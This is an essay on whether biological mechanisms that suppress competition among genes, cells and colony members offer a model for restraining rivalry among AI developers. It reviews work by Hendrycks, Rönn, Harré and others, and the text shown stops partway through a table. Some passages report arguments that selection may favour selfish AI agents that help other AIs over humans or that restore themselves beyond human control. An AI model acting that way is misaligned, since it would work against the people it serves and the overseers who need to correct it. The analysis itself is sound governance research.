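# How AI developers differ from cells, genes and colony members, and what that means for governing them

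## What is the comparison between AI developers and cells, genes or colony members?

Several times in the history of life, units that had competed with one another became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, cells formed bodies, and some solitary insects began living in colonies. In each case, the new whole limits what a part can gain at the expense of the others. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this history as a model for restraining competition between AI developers, the companies that build AI systems. They worry that a company afraid of falling behind its rivals will put less effort into safety.

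The comparison matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It argues by analogy that because certain arrangements restrain rivalry among cells or bees, similar ones might restrain rivalry among companies. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how the restraint works in biology and of what writers who apply evolution to AI claim.

### Selection at two levels

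Natural selection acts on any set of things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, called a Darwinian population. Organisms are the familiar case, but the definition also fits the cells of a tissue, the genes of a genome and, in some circumstances, groups.

Selection can therefore act at two levels at once, and in opposite directions. For example, suppose twenty microbes live in two groups of ten. Some are restrained and use their group's food slowly, and the rest are greedy. A greedy microbe always leaves more descendants than its restrained neighbours, but a group full of greedy microbes soon runs short of food.

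| | Descendants of restrained microbes | Descendants of greedy microbes | Restrained share before | Restrained share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 × 10 = 80 | 2 × 12 = 24 | 80% | 77% |
| Group B | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 20% | 11% |
| Both groups | 84 | 56 | 50% | 60% |

Restraint lost ground inside each group and still gained ground overall, because group A left almost three times as many descendants as group B. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects:

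average number of descendants × change in the trait's average = between-group term + within-group term

The between-group term measures how closely a group's output rises with its share of restrained members. The within-group term measures the same relation among the members of each group, averaged over the groups. For the twenty microbes, the equation gives 7 × 0.10 = 1.02 − 0.32. The 1.02 is the advantage of belonging to a restrained group, and the −0.32 is the disadvantage of being restrained among greedy neighbours.

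That negative number comes from lower-level selection, which is competition among the parts of a group that favors those gaining at the expense of the others or of the whole. If the two groups continued as they are, greedy microbes would eventually take over both. Restraint can last if groups keep dissolving and forming again, with the more productive ones contributing more members each time. It can also last under suppression, which is any mechanism that shrinks the within-group term by reducing what a part can gain by competing against other parts. Under complete suppression, all members of a group leave the same number of descendants, so a microbe can leave more only if its whole group does better.

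Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, ranks this mechanism beside kin selection as the second major force behind the evolution of cooperation. Kin selection is the spread of helpful behaviour among relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. Frank also points out that individuals are under constant pressure to take a larger share for themselves, so how a mechanism that suppresses competition could evolve needs explaining.

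### Major transitions and three ways of suppressing rivalry

A major transition in evolution occurs when formerly independent units become parts of a new, larger individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical criterion: the units could once reproduce independently and now reproduce only within the larger individual. A liver cell, for example, can divide but cannot produce a new animal. Biologists also use the term when a new system of inheritance appears, such as language, which often but not always coincides with a new kind of individual. The biologist John Maynard Smith wrote in 1988 that individuality at the higher level had required suppressing selection among the lower-level units that would disrupt the whole. Genes, cells and insects each provide an example of such suppression.

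Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm (gametes), each of which receives one chromosome from each pair. In fair meiosis, both chromosomes of a pair have an equal chance of entering a given gamete, so neither can gain by beating its partner, and each does better only if the organism has more offspring. Egbert Leigh described fair meiosis in these terms in 1971, and Frank treats it as perhaps the first biological problem that anyone understood as the repression of competition. Meiotic drive is an exception in which one chromosome gets into more than its share of the gametes at its partner's expense. The equal odds of fair meiosis evolved despite this kind of pressure to break them.

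A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more daughter cells, at least for a time. If its lineage escapes the body's control, the result is cancer. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn names three of the body's checks against cancer: limits on cell proliferation, regulation of cell death and division of labour among cells. According to Frank, Leo Buss was the first to suggest that the success of animals depended on repressing competition between cell lineages.

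Honeybee workers are females that do not mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat some of these eggs. This is a form of policing, which means suppression by members or an agent of the group, and it takes some resources to carry out. Relatedness (how much more likely than chance two members are to share a heritable trait) helps to explain this behaviour. When a queen has mated with many males, a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Frank cautions that egg-eating moves reproduction from the workers to the queen and does not in itself make the colony more productive. The colony gains if workers respond by laying fewer eggs and putting the effort into common tasks.

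These mechanisms have little in common beyond their effect. Something like a lottery determines which chromosomes are passed on, without any monitoring for cheating. A cell's own machinery restrains it for most of its life. Worker bees try to reproduce, but their nestmates destroy their eggs. Saying that AI governance should "work like a major transition" therefore doesn't specify a policy.

### Who applies evolution to AI, and to what

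The comparison between biology and human institutions is older than the debate about AI. Frank traces it to Richard Alexander, who started from fair meiosis and argued in 1979 that laws regulate the reproductive strivings of individuals and subgroups to keep the larger group united. On this account, social structures spread when they help a group compete against others by suppressing competition within it.

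Researchers disagree about whether human society has ever gone through a major transition. In the journal issue that Carmel and colleagues introduce, Dinah Davison and Richard Michod argue that human culture has already undergone one, while Daniel McShea gives four reasons for believing that no such transition has happened, is under way or will come soon. Paul Rainey suggests in the same issue that a future transition might join humans and AI in a single larger individual, provided that offspring inherit the interactions that affect fitness. His idea has no direct bearing on rival companies, because it concerns a union of people with machines. The editors call the field "still largely speculative".

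Throughout the literature, a writer may claim that AI systems are subject to natural selection or that the companies building them are. The two claims need separate evidence.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes mainly about AI systems. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three, because they differ in design, developers build new versions from old ones, and users adopt some far more widely than others. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. He also argues that the forces that make animals cooperate would not protect people, since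 kin selection would tend to favour AIs that help other AIs, and groups made up only of AIs would outcompete groups that included humans.

In this argument, companies are the environment in which AI systems are selected. Competing corporations and militaries hand more decisions to AI agents, and those that accept looser constraints gain an advantage. Hendrycks cites the history of AI methods as evidence that competition has been eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later deep-learning systems were more capable and much harder to understand. This history shows that developers chose performance over transparency, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry between companies drove the choice, since a single developer with no rivals would also have had reason to adopt the method that worked better.

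Hendrycks recommends regulating AI much as the United States regulates aircraft, and urges corporations and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". The second recommendation is close to what biologists call suppression. Hendrycks supports it mainly by pointing to the size of the threat and observing that external danger can lead individuals to set aside their differences.

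*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is an early paper in the debate, and later work on AI systems has made its conclusion more conditional. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models when selection among competing AI lineages would favour alignment, roughly behaviour that serves people. In this model, an aligned lineage must receive some advantage that its competitors do not, so mutual benefit is not enough. If that advantage is targeted too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment at all. The same happens if AI systems become too able to restore themselves without human help, even if the advantage is targeted perfectly. Selection therefore need not produce selfish AI, but the conditions under which it favours alignment are limited. This result applies to lineages of AI systems, and a claim about companies would need a separate model.

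Kristian Rönn co-founded the carbon-accounting firm Normative and earlier worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (The Jim Rutt Show, *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*). His book *The Darwinian Trap*, which he summarised in three posts in 2024, argues that selection pressures push people, firms and states into harming one another. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* argues that evolution operates on anything that shows variation, selection and retention, including companies and countries. For example, a social media platform that introduces endless scrolling holds its users' attention longer, so its competitors have to follow and the feature becomes standard across the industry. Rönn calls pressures that reward such short-sighted behaviour "Darwinian demons", and he counts the race between the United States and China towards superintelligence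 among their effects.

One reader of the post, citing the philosopher Samir Okasha, objected that evolution is not an optimisation algorithm. Another replied that Okasha accepts in his book that selection is an optimising process to some degree. This disagreement matters little for the comparison with AI developers, because a practice can spread through an industry and do harm whether or not the process as a whole optimises anything.

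Rönn makes the most explicit use of major transitions in the discussion of AI competition. A table of eight stages, from simple molecules through genes, cells and insect societies to nations, pairs a destructive form of competition at each stage with the adaptation that overcame it. For example, short strands of RNA copy themselves faster than long ones and would have crowded out any strand long enough to carry useful information, but membranes probably sheltered the longer strands. The final row, for the present day, lists countries and enterprises competing for power and resources, with a question mark in place of a solution, which leaves open whether the series continues.

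The last post, *The Great Bootstrap*, discusses what could fill the gap. Rönn starts with five mechanisms of cooperation from the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. He sets aside kin selection, direct exchange of favours and cooperation within close networks as too narrow for the purpose, and keeps reputation and multi-level selection. He first defines multi-level selection in the usual way, as cooperative groups outcompeting less cooperative ones, but for human civilisation he describes it as a dominant global actor that makes rules and punishes those who break them. These descriptions do not match, because a single global authority has no rival groups to outcompete. Any restraint it produces comes from suppression, so the success of cooperative groups elsewhere in nature is no evidence that it would work.

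Rönn compares states giving up power to such an authority with cells combining into a body, and notes that states seldom do so voluntarily. He prefers to rely on reputation, with a market that would score each company by its expected effect on things people value. A company that did business with a low-scoring one would see its own score fall. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might then refuse to supply a reckless AI developer for fear that it would lose access to machines from its own supplier, ASML. The proposal depends on firms caring about their scores, and Rönn looks to pension funds, which hold $51 trillion in assets in OECD countries, to make them care.

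*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a paper on the use of AI agents inside firms, gives the most formal version of the comparison. Its table matches biological terms with economic ones: a gene or cell corresponds to a person or firm, a network of regulatory genes to institutions, and genetic replication to learning and social transmission. The firm appears both as a part, corresponding to the cell, and as a whole whose success corresponds to an organism's fitness. This works as a general scheme, since a firm is made up of people and also belongs to an industry. But an argument about restraining developers needs to treat the firm as a part, while most of Harré's analysis treats it as a whole.

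Harré extends the Price equation so that humans and AI agents have separate within-group terms. Rules can then reduce destructive competition inside the group. These rules are principles, such as clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions, that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that successfully manage a shared resource. Harré illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each serves one year in jail, and if both defect, each serves two. A player who defects alone goes free while the other serves three years, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Harré then adds a penalty that grows with a player's record of past defections. Once it exceeds one year, cooperating is better in either case.

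The arithmetic is sound, but the example assumes an institution that can already detect and punish every defection. Management may come close to this inside a firm. Among independent AI developers, creating such an institution is a large part of the problem. Harré's closest example is ICANN, which has coordinated internet domain names since 1998 with the participation of governments, companies, civil society and technical experts.

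### Six inferences about governing developers

Six conclusions about AI developers can be drawn from the biology, some of which these writers endorse and some of which they reject.

1. Restraint will emerge from competition between groups. Among the twenty microbes, the more restrained group outgrew the greedier one. Alliances or countries whose developers hold back might likewise do better than others, so that restraint spreads without anyone imposing it. Rönn warns against counting on this, because people can only look back on a history in which life survived. He imagines ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem and a recurring risk of self-destruction. After 126 generations one room is left, and its inhabitants conclude that life is stable. (The figures work if a sixth of the surviving rooms fail in each generation.)

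2. A common origin or merged interests will produce restraint. The cells of a body descend from a single cell, so a cell that gives up its own reproduction still helps copies of its genes. Developers with shared owners or a shared mission might hold back for a comparable reason.

3. Rivals can police one another. Worker bees do so without any central authority, and Rönn's reputation market would have companies sanction each other through their supply chains.

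4. Cutting what a developer can gain over its rivals reduces harmful competition. Fair meiosis is the model here, since a chromosome has nothing to win from its partner. Harré's penalties and Hendrycks's call to remove competitive pressure both depend on the same idea.

5. The authority must cover every competitor. One lineage of cells that escapes control can kill the body. Rönn fears that some countries will drop safety rules in order to attract AI companies, much as tax havens attract capital, and concludes that governance has to be global.

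6. Control over who may "reproduce" protects the whole. Bodies limit cell division, and bees destroy eggs. For developers, the counterpart would be control over who may train or copy powerful models. Rönn suggests locks built into computer chips that would prevent the training of uncertified models above a certain size.

### A test for the analogy

Each of these inferences carries over to AI developers only if the feature that produces the result in biology is also present among developers, or if something else there has the same effect. Listing similarities or differences does not settle this. For example, developers have no chromosomes, but that alone is no objection to the fourth inference.

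AI systems differ from organisms in ways that undermine some inferences from one to the other but not all. Heredity matters to natural selection because it makes later generations resemble earlier ones. AI systems have no genes, but Hendrycks points out that the Price equation requires only resemblance, which copying or modifying software provides, so the inference about natural selection still applies. The inference about kin selection between AI systems and people fails, because kin selection depends on heritable information that the helper and the recipient share. Hendrycks finds that humans and AIs share far too little of it and that nothing takes its place.

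The same test applies to matched terms like those in Harré's table. Harré compares a firm's routines to genes, since both store information and change under selection, and adds that routines operate within governance structures that people have designed. The likeness supports the claim that successful routines tend to spread, but not that they spread only by trial and error, because someone in a firm can choose a routine in advance.

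An inference that fails the test may still be true for other reasons. For example, Rönn argues for global rules because companies might move to the most permissive country, and one can assess how likely that is from the behaviour of companies and governments, without reference to cells.

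## Do AI developers, or the group they form, reproduce?

The first inference is that competition between groups will produce restraint without anyone imposing it. Restraint became more common among the twenty microbes because the restrained group left more descendants than the greedy one. A single AI developer might reproduce by giving rise to new companies, or the whole group of developers might reproduce by giving rise to new groups. Only group reproduction would support the inference. If only developers reproduced, selection would favour whatever helped a developer beat its rivals, which is lower-level selection.

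### Why reproduction matters

A body's limits on cell division depend on many parts working together. Selection can build something this complex when many groups leave offspring groups that resemble them, with some variation. Useful changes spread as the groups carrying them multiply, and harmful ones disappear with their groups.

For example, suppose a mechanism of suppression requires three changes, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a given group in a given generation. Among a thousand groups, the first change appears within a generation or two. If the groups carrying it double their share every generation, they replace the others in about ten generations, and the second change can then appear in any of a thousand groups that already have the first. The mechanism can be in place after about 35 generations. A single long-lived group would need about a thousand generations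 for each change, and a fatal change at any point would end the process.

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) follows the biologist Leigh Van Valen in distinguishing three modes of selection. Each has a counterpart among developers.

| Mode | What counts as success | Example in nature | Counterpart among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
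| Persistence | Lasting longer than competitors | A single-celled organism that survives hard times as a dormant cyst | Staying in business while rivals fail |
| Growth | Capturing more resources | A clone of aspen trees spreading over a hillside | Gaining customers, staff and computing |
| Reproduction | Leaving more surviving offspring | Most familiar animals | Giving rise to new companies |

All organisms undergo selection in all three modes, but McShea thinks only the reproductive mode produces complex adaptations, because it tests many variants at once. A useful mutation in one aspen stem, for example, spreads no faster than that stem grows. Human societies sometimes split or found colonies, but he thinks most have probably produced no daughter societies. They mainly persist and grow, so selection among them would be too slow and too weak to turn them into tightly organised individuals.

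He has three other reasons for doubting that human societies have gone through a major transition. First, people belong to many overlapping groups, such as a family, an employer and a tennis club, so few human groups are separate enough for selection to act on them as wholes. Second, human division of labour is reversible. A fireman can become a piano player, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Third, the parts of a larger individual tend to lose structures they no longer need. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lost many of their genes, but people living in societies have lost nothing comparable.

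These reasons apply at least as strongly to AI developers. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and supplies it with computing power, so competitors are not clearly separate. Developers can change their products and business models, and no frontier developer has lost the ability to train models because another company trains them.

McShea calls his judgements impressionistic and names data that would test them, such as rates of reproduction and growth for societies and for organisms. He also allows that societies may have become individuals in some other way.

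In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) makes lack of reproduction the central objection to treating societies as units of selection. To be units of selection, societies must form a Darwinian population, which requires them to reproduce as societies. Nejad Kourki draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who notes that each community of foragers competed with only a few others and that they replaced one another slowly. People nevertheless adapted quickly to new conditions, so selection among communities probably played a minor part. Counting a community's growth as reproduction doesn't help, since a large tree is not fitter merely because it has more cells.

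A defender of the comparison could reply that this definition is too strict and that a cohesive, cooperative society should count as an individual. Nejad Kourki answers that reproduction explains how a higher-level unit accumulates adaptations, so a looser definition loses that explanation. This answer is convincing for the first inference, because calling the AI industry an individual in some loose sense gives no reason to expect its members to become restrained.

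### Are spin-offs offspring?

Developers occasionally give rise to other developers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and others later helped found Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

Whether these companies are OpenAI's offspring depends on what reproduction is. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives three marks of it, which he says could apply even to things that are not biological:

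1. A new individual appears. This separates reproduction from growth. A new OpenAI office would be growth, but Anthropic is a separate company with its own owners.
2. Specific existing individuals are the main cause of the new one. OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders much of their experience, but they left by their own choice and raised money from outside investors.
3. Parent and offspring are of the same kind. Both companies train frontier models.

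The second mark is the doubtful one. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, a herd of buffalo that grows and then splits. He prefers a permissive view on which reproduction comes in degrees, because the reasoning that only the buffalo have reproduced, not the herd, would also make the birth of a child just the reproduction of cells followed by a certain arrangement of them. On the permissive view, a spin-off is a marginal case of reproduction.

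Even so, spin-offs could not spread restraint the way offspring can in natural selection. Selection can build up restraint only if restrained parents leave more offspring than others and those offspring are restrained too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements with its leadership, including over how to handle safety, so the new company differed from its parent in the trait it would have needed to inherit. If careless developers lose more staff to cautious start-ups, they leave more offspring, but those offspring do not inherit their carelessness.

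OpenAI also had only three well-known spin-offs in its first decade, far fewer than the thousands of trials that make reproduction effective. A developer does not succeed by having spin-offs, because it loses staff to them and gains competitors.

Companies in general are a more promising population. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, compare about 200 nations, with a generation time of roughly 250 years, with an estimated 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average. They expect companies to adapt much faster. But they also expect selection to favour companies that acquire resources regardless of the harm to outsiders or the future, because companies, unlike nations, do not depend on keeping a territory habitable. Faster evolution among companies could therefore make restraint harder.

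### One planet and one group of developers

For restraint to evolve across the whole industry, there would have to be many industries, each with its own developers, and the restrained industries would have to outlast the others or reproduce more. Waring and his co-authors describe this difficulty for the global environment in a four-step argument and call it the population structure problem.

1. Over the very long term, competition between groups drives human cultural evolution. This requires a population of groups.
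2. Managing the planet sustainably requires global technical and legal systems that enforce cooperation between groups. Such systems could evolve among many global societies.
3. Systems for managing a resource tend to appear only after a society has reached the resource's scale. Strong fines for pollution, for instance, are more common within nations than between them.
4. The groups that exist today are smaller than the planet and share its environment. Competition among them favours traits that help each one extract resources and outcompete the rest.

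Global management could therefore evolve by group selection only if there were many global societies, each controlling its own planet. Waring and colleagues point out that we have only one.

The argument carries over to AI if the harm from reckless development crosses borders. Suppose ten blocs of countries would each normally grow by 10 points a year. A bloc whose developers race gains 2 more points, but the racing causes 10 points of harm through accidents and misuse. The outcome depends on who suffers the harm.

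| Growth of a bloc | Harm spreads evenly over all ten blocs | Harm stays in the bloc that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained bloc, when five blocs race | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| Racing bloc, when five blocs race | 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Any bloc, when all ten race | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Any bloc, when none race | 10 | 10 |

If the harm from racing spreads across all the blocs, racing blocs always outgrow restrained ones, even though every bloc does better when none race than when all ten do. Restrained blocs grow faster once more than a fifth of the harm stays in the bloc that caused it, because a fifth of the 10 points of harm cancels the 2-point gain from racing.

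Competition between countries might therefore reward good rules on AI products that mainly endanger a country's own citizens, such as faulty diagnostic software, but it would not reward a country for preventing a disaster that would harm its rivals equally. The environmental evidence fits this pattern. Waring and colleagues note that in models where groups evolve sustainable habits, each group controls its own local resources. Countries do protect resources within their territory, for example through oil reserves and environmental quality rules.

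The blocs in this example grow but do not reproduce. Selection among them can still matter, because growth alone can spread racing, a simple policy that a government can adopt or copy quickly. A working system of global restraint has many parts that must fit together, and growth is poor at assembling them. The lack of reproduction is therefore a greater obstacle to restraint than to racing.

Competition between blocs can also increase cooperation inside them. In Maine, rivalry between gangs of lobster fishers seems to have strengthened cooperation within each gang. Similarly, a government that fears a foreign rival might get its own developers to share computing or research, which would suppress competition at home and make the bloc a stronger competitor abroad. Waring and colleagues warn of a path on which competition selects for ever more competitive societies, and cite the role of the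 Second World War and the Cold War in the development of nuclear weapons. They add that there is not yet enough evidence to say how realistic this path is.

The theory behind the population structure problem is largely untested, as its proponents acknowledge. Their data show that richer and healthier nations emit more carbon per person, and that companies with more revenue emit more in total. This pattern would appear if selection favoured emissions, but also if prosperity simply used energy. In *Evolution and sustainability*, the introduction to the journal issue where the argument appeared, Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024) call the problem the "one planet problem" and describe it as important and controversial.

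They also discuss persistence selection, a mechanism that needs only one system. Unstable arrangements of the system collapse and new ones form until one is stable enough to last. Waring and colleagues reply that this would be very slow on a global scale and would have to overcome faster selection among smaller groups. With AI, another problem is that the process removes unstable arrangements only when they collapse, and people might not recover from the first collapse.

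Groups can sometimes reproduce because of how their surroundings are structured. Bourrat (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, calls such a structure an ecological scaffold. In one model, cells live on separate patches and periodically disperse to new ones, so the cells on each patch behave like a group with offspring, although they have evolved no means of reproducing together. Scaffolds could help explain how a transition begins. As *Design for an Individual* points out, the first changes that bind parts together cannot be adaptations of a larger individual that does not yet exist.

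A government could build something similar for AI by letting several regions try different rules and then extending the most successful ones. This could work for harms that stay within a region. But someone would have to draw the boundaries, judge the results and copy the successful rules, so the resulting restraint would be partly designed.

### Can restraint spread without offspring groups?

Some researchers believe that cultural evolution does not need societies to have offspring. Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, suggest that selection acts on groups of traditions that people pass on. Their main example is the eating of large animals by early humans, who had to find suitable stone, make tools from it, obtain a carcass and butcher it. Each practice is of little use without the others, and people can learn them as a set and pass the set on accurately.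 It can then spread from one band to another without any band producing a new one. Davison and Michod conclude that people and their traditions may together form a new kind of individual.

AI developers have practices that fit this description. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that linked tests for dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model would need, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. The tests, thresholds and safeguards in such a framework make little sense separately. Rivals quickly adopted all three together, so the combination spread without any company reproducing.

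Nejad Kourki objects that traditions resemble an individual's traits more than they resemble individuals. This is a reasonable objection to calling the result a major transition, but it matters less for governance, because a useful practice can spread whatever biologists call it. A more serious limitation is that some parts of a framework are harder to adopt than others. A developer can easily copy the tests, but it could lose its position if it promises to stop training while competitors continue. The easy parts will therefore probably spread further than the hard ones, and restraint depends on the hard ones. Davison and Michod themselves are unsure whether the rules and punishments that limit conflict between people evolved as such mechanisms do in biology.

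In a related account from economics, *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) treats a company's habits and routines as replicators, meaning things that get copied, and the company as their interactor, meaning the thing whose success or failure determines which of them survive. Copying counts as replication if the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles it, the information that makes them alike comes from the original, and one thing becomes two. If a developer learned a rival's method of testing models by hiring its staff, the copying of that method would meet all four conditions.

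This largely answers the objection that developers have too few offspring, since a successful company's routines can spread by imitation. But it does not help the group, because if the company is the interactor, the routines that spread are those that help companies succeed. Costly restraint will spread only if customers, insurers or governments make it profitable.

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) makes the broadest case for a human transition. It measures societies over 12,000 years by three criteria. *Size* is the number of people in the largest political unit, which grew from hundreds to more than a billion. *Specialisation* is roughly the number of occupations, which rose from between two and four in Palaeolithic societies to 5,412 in a current US government list. *Inseparability* means individuals or small groups cannot leave and survive entirely on their own, and Carmel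 thinks it has been nearly complete since the first city-states of Mesopotamia. All three also increase when cells form bodies or insects form colonies.

Carmel acknowledges that people have not divided into breeders and non-breeders, as cells and ants have. Following the biologist Eva Jablonka, he argues that a cultural transition does not require such a division, because a society can become more complex when its members merely change their behaviour. If he is right, a lack of reproduction does not prevent higher levels of organisation from developing.

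His measurements show that organisation has increased, but give little evidence about the cause. He follows only the largest society at each time and records its peaks but not the collapses. He also grants that each trend could arise without a transition. Nejad Kourki adds that people can become completely dependent on their society without the society becoming able to reproduce.

Frontier AI developers depend on specialised suppliers, such as TSMC for chips, and TSMC depends on ASML for machines. By Carmel's criteria, developers are therefore increasingly inseparable from their supply chain. They are not inseparable from one another, because they do much the same work and each could carry on if a rival closed. Any integration taking place gives developers a reason to keep their suppliers in business, but no comparable reason to protect a competitor.

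### What follows if restraint has to be designed

The first inference fails where harm from AI crosses borders, including in the disasters that most worry writers who use the biological comparison. A government cannot assume that its caution will make its bloc more successful and lead others to imitate it. Unless something changes the rewards, competition among blocs will tend to favour those that race.

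This does not make global restraint impossible. Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change without any selection among planets. Waring and colleagues note that such agreements need far less cooperation than a full evolutionary transition would. They recommend changing the direction of selection, through treaties for nations and market regulation for companies, and mention carbon taxes, tariffs and clubs of countries that agree on climate policy. In the example of the ten blocs, a penalty of more than 2 points on racing would give restrained blocs the advantage, but it would be hard to get the blocs that benefit from racing to accept it. Waring and colleagues concede that global governance goes against the interests of existing groups, and place their hopes in foresight and planning.

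Companies can also organise some restraint among themselves. Jørgensen and colleagues describe SeaBOS, a coalition that some of the largest seafood companies formed with scientists' help to make their industry more sustainable. They note that there are still few such examples.

Designed restraint also lacks the evidence that supports restraint in biology. The controls on cell division in animals remain from an enormous number of trials, most of which left no trace. A treaty between AI powers would be among the first of its kind, and even if its drafters closely copied the logic of those controls, the controls' success would not be evidence that the treaty would work. The drafters would need other evidence. For example, they could first try parts of the treaty among a few countries, where a mistake would do limited damage and the members could still change the rules.

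## What does a single-cell start do for a body, and does anything do it for developers?

The second inference is that a common origin will produce restraint. Unlike competition between groups, a common origin acts directly on the parts, because cells descended from the same founder have little to gain by competing with each other. The best-known example is the single-cell bottleneck, the stage at which a new body consists of one cell. If AI developers had a similar link, they might restrain themselves even though they form only one group, which leaves no offspring.

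### How the bottleneck works

When one cell divides repeatedly, all its descendants carry the same genes apart from copying errors. The cells therefore have almost no heritable differences for selection within the body to act on, and the within-group term of the Price equation is close to zero.

Mutations accumulate as a body grows, and some make a cell multiply at the body's expense. Starting from a single cell limits the damage in the next generation. Suppose a tenth of an animal's reproductive cells carry such a mutation. If each offspring grew from a random clump of a hundred cells, nearly every offspring would start with around ten mutants, which could exploit the other ninety cells. If each offspring grows from one cell, nine in ten have no mutant cells and one in ten is made entirely of them. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that a body made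 entirely of uncooperative cells does badly against bodies of cooperators, so selection between bodies removes the mutation. Most cancers never reach the next generation, because they die with the body in which they arose.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested the idea on a bread mould whose colonies can fuse with their neighbours. They grew eight lines of a normal strain and eight of a mutant strain that could not fuse, starting each strain from a single spore. They then moved 1% of the spores to fresh medium 31 times, or about 205 generations. The lines that could not fuse produced as many spores at the end as at the start. In the lines that could fuse, output fell on average to a third, and all eight contained cheats. These grew poorly alone but did well after fusing with normal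 mould, mainly by lowering the normal mould's output.

Every spore is a single cell, so both strains went through a bottleneck at each transfer. Fusion cancelled the bottleneck's effect by mixing the descendants of different spores. A single-cell start therefore protects cooperation only if the resulting group stays separate from others. Even separation did not protect it completely, because three of the lines that could not fuse also contained low-yielding types, which may have lived on substances leaking from their neighbours.

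Among social amoebae, even a little mixing of genetically different cells leaves room for cheats. These amoebae live as single cells until food runs out, then gather into a stalk topped with spores. In one wild species, relatedness within these groups averages 0.98, yet some amoebae still form more than their share of the spores and leave others to form the stalk, which dies. When researchers kept relatedness low in the laboratory, many strains lost the ability to build the structure. The researchers tested a few of these strains, and three-quarters of those could cheat their ancestors, according to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*.

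Starting every generation from a single cell, a strict bottleneck, seems to matter less once bodies exist. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Bodies whose cells cannot live alone have evolved only where groups form by cell division. But among these lineages, those with a strict bottleneck had no more cells or cell types than those without one. Howe and colleagues counted any species that can also bud or split as lacking a strict bottleneck. Many such species still sometimes start from one cell, which may be enough to provide the benefits of a bottleneck.

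The single-cell start may have evolved for reasons other than reducing conflict. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* suggests, based on a model, that releasing single cells is often the best way for a parent group to stay large and keep the advantages of its size.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours helping others at a cost to oneself. Hamilton's rule is

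r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose that a helper gives up 2 offspring and the recipient has 3 more.

| Relationship | r × b | c | Does selection favour helping? | Benefit needed to justify a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones (r = 1) | 3 | 2 | Yes | More than 2 |
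| Full siblings (r = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | No | More than 4 |
| Unrelated (r = 0) | 0 | 2 | No | No benefit is enough |

When the members of a group are clones, selection favours anything that raises the group's total output, which is why a skin cell can give up reproduction altogether. Help between unrelated individuals has to bring some return to the helper.

The r in the rule measures relatedness at the gene that affects the behaviour, and overall similarity is only a guide to it. Howe and colleagues point out that no other member of the group has a new mutation, so r is 0 for that mutation even if the cells are otherwise identical. Similarly, two developers could share nearly all their methods and still differ in their willingness to hold back.

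### Did the first bodies have rivals to control?

The usual account of major transitions is that the parts were rivals until something suppressed their rivalry. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, reject this account for the origin of both bodies and insect colonies with permanent worker castes. A clonal cell is as closely related to other cells' descendants as to its own. In a colony whose queen mates with only one male in her life, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, at 0.5. If she gives up 2 offspring to raise 3 siblings, she exchanges 0.5 × 2 for 0.5 × 3. Relatedness cancels out in both cases, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, and there is no conflict to reduce. (The sibling row of the table gives a different answer because it concerns helping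 a sibling to breed, which produces nieces and nephews.)

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees about bodies. The first bodies formed when daughter cells stayed attached to the cell that produced them, and these bodies were too small for mutations to matter. But he disagrees about colonies, because members of a family are not genetically identical. He divides becoming a permanent worker into three decisions, and only the first is free of conflict.

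| Decision | What the worker compares | Who has conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | Siblings (0.5) with her own offspring (0.5) | Nobody |
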